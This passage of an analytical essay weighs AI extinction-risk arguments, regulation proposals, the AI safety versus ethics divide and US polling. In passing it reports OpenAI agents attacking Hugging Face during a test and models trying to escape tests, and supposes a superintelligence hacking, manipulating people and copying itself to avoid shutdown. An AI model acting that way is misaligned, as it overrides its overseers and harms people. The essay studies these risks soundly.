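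| Risk of extinction | Lives saved on average if testing removes 1% of the risk | Lives saved on average if testing removes 0.01% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 80 | 0.8 |

Even the weak testing programme beats the health programme at Hubinger's figure, but the health programme is far better if the risk is one in a million. The two options break even at a risk of 1 in 8,000 if testing works well and 1 in 80 if it works badly. People argue much more about the probability of extinction than about how far a given policy would lower it, but the result depends equally on both. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it does not rely on longtermism.

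Huang rejects the probabilities. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him as saying of Hinton's warning, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He is right that Hinton's 10 per cent did not come from an experiment, but neither did his own estimate of a 0 per cent chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. Huang's estimate also covers a period that ends several years earlier than Hinton's, so the two men disagree less than it seems.

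Hinton replies that he gives numbers only to show that the danger is serious. He told the *Guardian* in an interview that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

A government that cannot tell which expert is right can weigh their estimates by how likely each is to be correct. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is correct, and a nine-in-ten chance that there is no risk, its own estimate should be 1 per cent. It could reach an estimate near zero only by being almost certain that he is wrong. But the same reasoning could make any alarming claim look urgent, so the government needs some evidence for the one-in-ten chance. The agent incidents provide a little. A gut feeling is still a poor basis for precise comparisons, and it justifies modest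 precautions more easily than a halt to the whole industry.

### Acting before the harm occurs

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and officials then changed the rules. Hinton objects to waiting for an AI disaster because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance".

Richards and his co-authors, who are sceptics, expected checkpoints at which people could still intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, manipulate people into helping it, and keep copies of itself in many places so that nobody could easily switch it off. This argument is partly true by definition, since a superintelligence is assumed to be better than people at nearly everything. It applies less to weaker systems, which people might still be able to stop.

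Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system. But developers would have to recognise the danger beforehand, and new abilities often surprise them. Competing companies would also all have to hold back, and no lab joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

The speed of AI progress leaves little time to act. In June 2026, Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

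Early laws have drawbacks too. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He has seen this in Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company sets requirements for future models in advance, he writes, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He therefore asked lawmakers only for transparency at first, and Anthropic supported a California transparency law in 2025.

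He now wants binding rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. In November he also proposed "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Such limits would be hard to enforce. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspectors inside the companies, like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes.

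### Reliance on insiders

Much of this case relies on testimony from current and former employees of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous. But he does not want the head of the leading company to decide how fast AI develops, especially when that company is preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

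His objection is a stronger argument against self-regulation than against the warning. Hinton also opposes self-regulation and asks whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets. He complains that AI companies say they want regulation but reject any particular proposal, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. They think executives are prominent in the AI debate because of their power and resources, and would be even if no one talked about extinction.

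Outsiders depend on the companies for facts. According to Outlook India, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security organisations outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Experts' reputations cannot make up for the missing evidence. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and his fellow laureate LeCun disagree so much that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. This is a good reason to make outside access compulsory, whether one believes Hinton or LeCun.

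### Policies that serve both concerns

Many people in the safety community think that work on either set of worries makes work on the other easier. Outside access is the clearest example, since an auditor who can examine a model and its training data can check both whether it treats dark-skinned people worse and whether it tries to escape from a test. If companies have to disclose incidents, researchers can learn about discrimination as well as hacking. A liability law could cover both a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program and a business whose computers an AI agent breaks into.

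Compulsory testing laws would benefit both the AI safety and AI ethics communities only if the tests covered the concerns of both. Amodei's June proposal limits compulsory testing to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A model that discriminated against job applicants could pass every test. Adding a fifth category would cost much less than building a separate inspection system, since the testers would already be in place.

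Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei supports several of the ethics community's causes. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the US government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also proposes wage insurance for people who have to move to a worse-paid job. People who think extinction is unlikely could support all three policies.

### Policies on which they conflict

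A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Richards and his co-authors worried that limits on open release would hinder inspection and competition. But open release also lets a criminal remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Amodei wants strong security around the weights of advanced models. Giving approved researchers private access would aid inspection but leave the power with the company or agency that approves them. The conflict is much milder for small models, which have little dangerous ability to release.

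Rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power also divide the two concerns. They cover the systems most likely to escape control, but can miss hiring programs and face recognition systems that do harm with very little computing power. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the largest models in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more disruptive, though he also worried about the burden on the state's AI companies. A legislature with time to pass two laws can address both concerns by regulating the largest models by size and hiring software by use.

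The limits that Amodei wants companies to agree on could require an exemption from competition law. People who already think that a few companies have too much power would find it hard to welcome an exemption that lets those companies make agreements with each other.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the distraction hypothesis but concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data may reduce present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

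The hardest objection is that this argument neglects people whom AI already harms. The table of expected losses counts only deaths, so it omits a woman whom a biased program turns down for a job and a man whom the police arrest because of a false face match. Safety advocates reply that extinction would kill these people too, and Swoboda and colleagues note that many advocates care about both present and future risks. That is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it does not justify making the victims of present harms wait. A government also has a special duty to stop injustices that its own police or welfare offices commit, even if spending the money elsewhere would prevent more expected deaths.

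Safety researchers, in turn, complain that the ethics community's recommendations can be hard to turn into engineering requirements. Suppose a law requires a hiring program to be fair, and 60 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified, compared with 30 of 100 from another. A program that makes no mistakes will recommend 60 from the first group and 30 from the second. To recommend 45 from each, it would have to reject 15 qualified people and accept 15 unqualified ones. An engineer cannot provide both accuracy and equal rates of recommendation here, so somebody has to decide which one the law requires.

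But ethics researchers have also developed tests that engineers can use, such as measuring face recognition error rates separately for each group. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty, since nobody has yet worked out how to specify their own central demand that a superintelligence stay under human control.

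## Whether there are really two camps

Alex Turner and Dario Amodei are hard to place in either the AI safety or the AI ethics camp. Turner ranks extinction first among AI risks but resigned over autonomous weapons, and Amodei wants limits on both government surveillance and the pace of AI research. Some researchers conclude that the two-camp picture is a caricature, while others have counted papers and co-authors and report a deep split. Both groups could be right, because people who never work together may still agree about much.

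### More than one disagreement

Bristow and colleagues describe a caricature of the two camps and then argue against it. In the caricature, people in the Ethics camp trace AI's harms to social causes and dismiss the excitement about AI as hype, while people in the Alignment camp look for technical solutions and believe the excitement. Bristow and colleagues also point out that even the names are misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in ethics, and someone whom the police mistreat because of biased software has a safety problem.

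They then list questions that divide people who work on AI: whether AI will soon do most of the economically useful work that humans do, whether anyone can put a number on intelligence, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether these companies gain when people talk about extinction, and whether it is dangerous to release powerful models openly. These five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, but the caricature of two camps covers only two of them. Some groups fit neither stereotype, including the "e/acc" movement, which wants to speed up AI, and many security professionals and open-source developers.

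The number of possible combinations is a poor guide to how many people hold each one. American voters could combine their views on taxes, guns and abortion in many ways, but a voter's opinion on one often predicts the others. Bristow and colleagues accept that answers to their questions may be correlated in the same way, and give no count of people with mixed views.

They also accept that some differences are real. People in Alignment generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in Ethics consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Alignment research mainly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics research prioritizes those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two also grew out of different disciplines. This is a large concession, because groups that differ in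 their central factual belief, values and training come close to being two camps, even if many people belong to neither.

The stronger part of Bristow and colleagues' argument is their warning that the two-camp story could become true because people believe it. For example, a researcher who expects hostility from the other side will not propose a joint paper. Political scientists call the lining up of opinions into opposing blocs ideological sorting, and they regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict.

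### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, raises a different objection, arguing that it is a mistake to separate existential risks from other AI risks. Writers on existential risk usually imagine a sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Hinton made the separation in 2023, when he told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

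Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe:

- On the decisive route, a superintelligence abruptly causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover.
- On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

The accumulative route resembles climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Kasirzadeh explains it with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections and grows through feedback. Surveillance can grow this way if citizens resist it and the government responds by watching them more closely. Eventually the system may cross a threshold, beyond which a small shock does enormous damage.

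Her main example is set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what has happened, so governments fail to coordinate a response and regional conflicts grow into wars.

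This scenario doesn't require a machine that outwits humanity or wants anything, so someone who agrees with Bender that superintelligence is a fantasy could still believe that AI poses an existential risk. It also gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation now.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic illustrates how a shock spreads, but it is a poor example of a collapse without recovery, which her hypothesis also requires. She does not estimate how likely such a collapse is, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. She answers critics who find the model too complex to be useful by saying that the world is complex and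 that regulators could watch for warning signs. Regulators would first have to know where the thresholds are, which she leaves for later work.

The argument also connects only some present harms to existential risk. Kasirzadeh chose harms that could weaken whole societies, and she acknowledges that others may not have that effect. An applicant rejected by a biased program has a complaint whether or not her rejection makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. People who accept both routes to existential catastrophe could still disagree about policy, because Kasirzadeh would address the decisive risk through central control of advanced AI and the accumulative risk through many separate bodies that each monitor a sector.

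### Concentrated power as a common cause

Another attempt to unite the two concerns focuses on the power of AI companies. A few firms make decisions that affect everyone, and hardly anybody can overrule them. If language models are only stochastic parrots, these firms are putting unreliable software in charge of important decisions, and if the models are close to superintelligence, the firms are risking everyone's lives. In both cases the remedy is outside control of the firms, so the two communities could campaign for it together without agreeing on what AI is.

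There is some support for this on both sides. Gebru and her co-authors included the concentration of power in their 2023 list of harms, and many people who fear extinction do not trust the leading labs to regulate themselves. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) raise the possibility of treating biased algorithms and loss of control as points on one scale, on which people increasingly lose the ability to decide for themselves, but they leave the question open.

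But many present harms do not come from powerful AI companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, to make decisions about them. Most of these programs use decades-old statistical methods and only a few variables, they write in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A local government could still harm people with such a program if every leading AI lab closed.

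Worries about the labs' power and worries about catastrophe can also support opposite policies, as they do on the open release of model weights. So people who agree that the labs have too much power may disagree about whether to break them up or put them under a regulator.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither camp. They call AI a normal technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Their view is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction, and partly a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

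The prediction depends on separating three steps that commentators often treat as one. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Progress in methods can be very fast, but the last step usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

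Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in Epic's tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the illness.

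Examples like this one could come from the ethics community, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring the usual problems of technology under capitalism, such as inequality. But unlike Bender, they do not object to the term "artificial intelligence", and they expect AI to transform the economy eventually. They also disagree with the safety community about superintelligence, which they call an incoherent idea as most people conceive of it.

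The risk of misuse is harder for them to dismiss. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their optimism about safety. They replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceding that a criminal does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders.

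They want governments to prepare defences rather than try to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully, and schools and hospitals could get help finding flaws in their computer systems. They doubt that restrictions on AI companies would gain much time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. But they do not oppose every restriction. They think testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders a head start, and they call limits on chip exports a modest measure.

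Their weakest claim is that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, though no customer had deployed them, so slow adoption does not always protect against harm.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and belief in superintelligence as contradictory worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. That might explain why people like the essay, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the ethics community in not expecting superintelligence, but they are closer to the safety community on whether AI deserves the excitement.

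### Who writes papers with whom

Unlike these arguments, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tried to measure how separate the communities are, by studying who writes papers together. It began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI.

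They wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and a list of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. Because many of these were irrelevant, they used a language model to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 researchers. When two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

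Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of its safety keywords by the number of its keywords from both lists. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored each researcher the same way, using all of that researcher's papers. For the network of collaborators, they kept only the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers.

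Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay within one community. In a group of six researchers, for example, Ana, Ben and Carl work on safety, and each has written a paper with the other two. Dina, Eva and Farid work on ethics, and Eva has written with both Dina and Farid. Carl and Dina have also written a paper together. Five of the six links stay within a community, so homophily is 83 per cent. Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three stay within safety, or 75 per cent. Of the three links that involve an ethics researcher, two stay within ethics, or 67 per cent. Both figures are below 83 per cent because the link between Carl and Dina counts against each community but only once in the total.

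The real figures are almost the same, at 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. With two sides of roughly equal size, about half of all links would fall within the same side by chance, so the preference for one's own side looks strong.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Their own tables rule this out, because 2,328 of the researchers in the network (51.0 per cent) are mixed. A pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher also cannot have written a paper together in this dataset, because their joint paper would contain no keywords from either list and the filter would have removed it. A network of only pure researchers would therefore have a homophily of 100 per cent.

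The three percentages fit together exactly if everyone counted belongs to one of two sides, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned mixed researchers to whichever side they were closer to, though they do not describe this step. If so, 83.1 per cent of links are between people who lean the same way, which is a weaker finding. The method also inflates this figure somewhat, because each joint paper adds the same keywords to the scores of everyone who wrote it, making co-authors look alike even if the rest of their work differs. A fairer test of the link between two co-authors would label them by the papers they wrote without each other.

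The 51 per cent is no better as a count of people who connect the two fields. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and just one of them in an abstract can get an ethics specialist counted as a mixed researcher. The lists also sort papers by vocabulary rather than by the harms their authors worry about. For example, "AI governance" is an ethics keyword, though many people who want to prevent extinction work on it, and "explainability" is a safety keyword despite ethics researchers' long-standing demand that automated decisions be explained.

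Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another. Ana can reach Dina in two steps, through Carl, and Farid in four. In the real network, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each community connect within five steps. To see what chance would produce, Roytburg and Miller kept all the links but shuffled the labels among the researchers many times, which gave 21.5 per cent. The gap is too large to be an accident. The figures for pairs within each community make it look less like a wall:

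| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers connect | Two ethics researchers connect | One of each connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, cross-community pairs are the least likely to connect, as one would expect of two camps. At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. The ethics community seems to consist of many small groups with few links between them, which would explain part of the distance between the two fields. At seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller omit this table from the version for the 2026 conference proceedings, but they link to their code and data, so others can check the result.

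Finally, Roytburg and Miller claim that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of researchers, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. But when they shuffle the labels, so that the two communities are random groups, the top 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most collaboration networks have a few people through whom many paths run. *What holds AI safety together*, an analysis of 200 papers by social science PhD students, describes a similar pattern inside AI safety, where a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together.

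To test fragility, Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected researchers and looked at the paths again. They compared the result with the shuffled networks and with networks whose links they had rewired at random, keeping each researcher's number of links the same. The table gives the share of cross-community paths that run through the top 5 per cent.

| Researchers removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
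|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled ones and 59 in the rewired ones, although they write that the real network's decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models" (the comparison networks). The share for the top 1 per cent drops to zero in all three after 100 removals. The homophily figures are somewhat better evidence, rising from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when the 400 best-connected researchers are removed. Prolific researchers do seem to produce much of the research that crosses the divide, although people with more papers also have more chances to write one on the other side's subject.

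The sample leaves out many of the people who quarrel in public. Roytburg and Miller excluded journals, company reports and preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Safety researchers often publish in these places or discuss new work on forums such as LessWrong, and policy organisations rarely present papers at machine learning conferences. Two ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The language model's instructions also gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, so much of the "safety" in the study may have little to do with catastrophe.

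### Shared topics, beliefs and policies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cover some of what is missing by comparing 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints from groups such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had to collect the safety papers by hand because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The lack of one is a sign of institutional separation, since ethics researchers have had two since 2018.

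The two groups' subjects differ in predictable ways. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, a topic none of the ethics papers investigated. But both groups study how to see inside models, whether standard tests measure what they should, and how criminals misuse AI. Their reasons often differ. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that someone can challenge a decision after a system fails, while a safety researcher wants one to prevent the failure.

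The two sets of abstracts have also become more alike over the years, mostly because the safety papers have moved towards the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They caution that scientists' use of AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. They also assigned each paper to one of two fields based on where they found it, so their study cannot show that there are two fields.

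However, researchers' topics and co-authors do not show whether they agree about AI risk or policy. Neither study covered researchers' views on how likely a catastrophe is or which laws they want. Two co-authors of a paper on face recognition may disagree completely about extinction, and two people who have never met may both want outside audits of AI companies.

Some of the sharpest opponents agree on a lot of policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and finds that the two sides have similar near-term policy priorities despite their fundamental disagreement about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers among the measures both sides support.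 Bristow and colleagues likewise think that Ethics and Alignment back many of the same proposals. But these are the judgements of a few writers who were looking for common ground, and ordinary members of each camp may agree less.

A survey of both communities, including members who work outside universities, could settle the matter if everyone answered the same questions about risks and laws. A general poll of AI researchers would be enough only if it also recorded which community, if any, each person belonged to. Suppose that 70 per cent of safety researchers and 10 per cent of ethics researchers expected a serious risk of extinction, but 80 per cent of safety researchers and 75 per cent of ethics researchers wanted compulsory audits. The two communities would then be divided on extinction, but a large majority of each would support an audit law.

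## What the public believes about AI risks

Pollsters have surveyed the American public about AI far more thoroughly than anyone has surveyed AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Most Americans share worries from both groups. They expect AI to eliminate jobs and reduce people's privacy, and most are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. The share who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded.

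How a pollster finds people also matters. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population. Quinnipiac University does this by calling randomly generated phone numbers. Pew Research Center, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the polling company Ipsos question people mostly online, but recruit them at random, usually by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Opt-in panels take anyone who signs up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five probability surveys and leaves out opt-in polls. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

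### Jobs, privacy and the general mood

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In its survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally, according to Roser. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that only 37 per cent were more concerned in 2021. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the different wording alone probably does not explain the 15-point rise.

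Young adults in the US have become as concerned about AI as older adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, the first majority in that age group.

Much of the worry is about jobs. In the same survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Young Americans growing increasingly wary of AI*. Also in June, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 people from its probability panel for Reuters. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of respondents feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with fairly similar shares across ages and levels of education.

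The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect people expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. It split the areas between a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. Sixty-nine per cent expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61 per cent on children's safety online and 58 per cent on jobs. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, according to the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

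These 13 areas include privacy, work and the environment, which ethics researchers study. They leave out discrimination, the subject those researchers are best known for, as well as extinction and loss of control, so the results cannot show how people would rank the two communities' main concerns.

Opinion on data centres changed fastest. Opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys. The 1,241 people who answered both surveys shifted by about as much, so the rise was not due to a change in who took part. Their expectations for AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed.

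The alarming news of summer 2026 did not change Americans' general view of AI much. Quinnipiac polls found that 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. But because the question was about daily life, the answers may not reflect a growing fear of catastrophe.

### Extinction and the wording of questions

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of a probability sample of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, found that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. In the same survey, according to ABC's report, carried in The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*,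 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

Both polls can be right because they measured different things. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Ipsos asked about the size of the risk. People who think a disaster is merely possible can still say they are somewhat concerned, just as a homeowner may worry about fire and buy insurance without thinking the risk is high.

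Suppose 100 people answer both questions. Thirty-three think extinction is a serious prospect. Another 40 put the chance at about 1 in 50, which they would not call high, but they worry because extinction would kill everyone they know. The remaining 27 are not worried. From the same set of views, Quinnipiac would report that 73 per cent are concerned and Ipsos would report that 33 per cent see a high risk.

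The headline figures also depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. The other risks included in a survey may also have affected people's answers. Ipsos asked about extinction along with hacking and job losses, which are already happening, and extinction may seem remote by comparison.

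A poll for *Politico* offered more levels of risk. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. This poll deserves less weight than the other two because nothing in the published accounts suggests that Public First recruited people at random. Even so, the strongest answers in all three are similar:

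| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | With milder answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| *Politico*, September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% significant risk or almost certain | 63% at least moderate risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction | 33% high risk | Not reported |

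Between a third and two fifths of Americans seem to take the danger from AI very seriously, and another quarter to a third worry about it somewhat.

Pollsters get a different figure again when they ask people whether they agree with a statement. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 70 per cent agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still agree that governments should try to prevent it, so neither figure measures how many people expect it.

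In May 2023, before the agent incidents, 61 per cent of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is close to *Politico*'s 63 per cent, but the questions differ too much for the two figures to show whether the fear has grown.

Democrats and Republicans differ less over the risk of extinction than over some present harms. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66 and 36 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. The gap was smaller still in *Politico*'s poll, where about 70 per cent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

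The critics have not convinced most of the public that extinction warnings are advertising. Only 26 per cent in *Politico*'s poll thought AI leaders were issuing them as a marketing stunt. Many people evidently believe the warnings despite distrusting the executives who give them, since 74 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Misuse and autonomous agents

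Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. YouGov surveys a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population, so agreement with Quinnipiac's random sample makes its result easier to trust.

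The 52 per cent who worry more about misuse may be thinking of present harms, such as a swindler imitating a relative's voice or a government tracking protesters, or of a catastrophic risk, such as a terrorist designing a virus. They therefore don't necessarily side with the ethics community. Those who worry more about agents may fear extinction, or they may have read about the attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac also made people choose between the two worries, while CBS let them report both, and a majority worried about each.

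### Slowing down and regulating AI

Poll results on the pace of AI also depend on the options offered. In *Politico*'s poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing may prefer a slowdown if offered one. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

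In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Reuters and Ipsos have used a probability panel for larger surveys, including the one in June and another in August 2025, described in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), but the account of the September poll does not mention such a panel.

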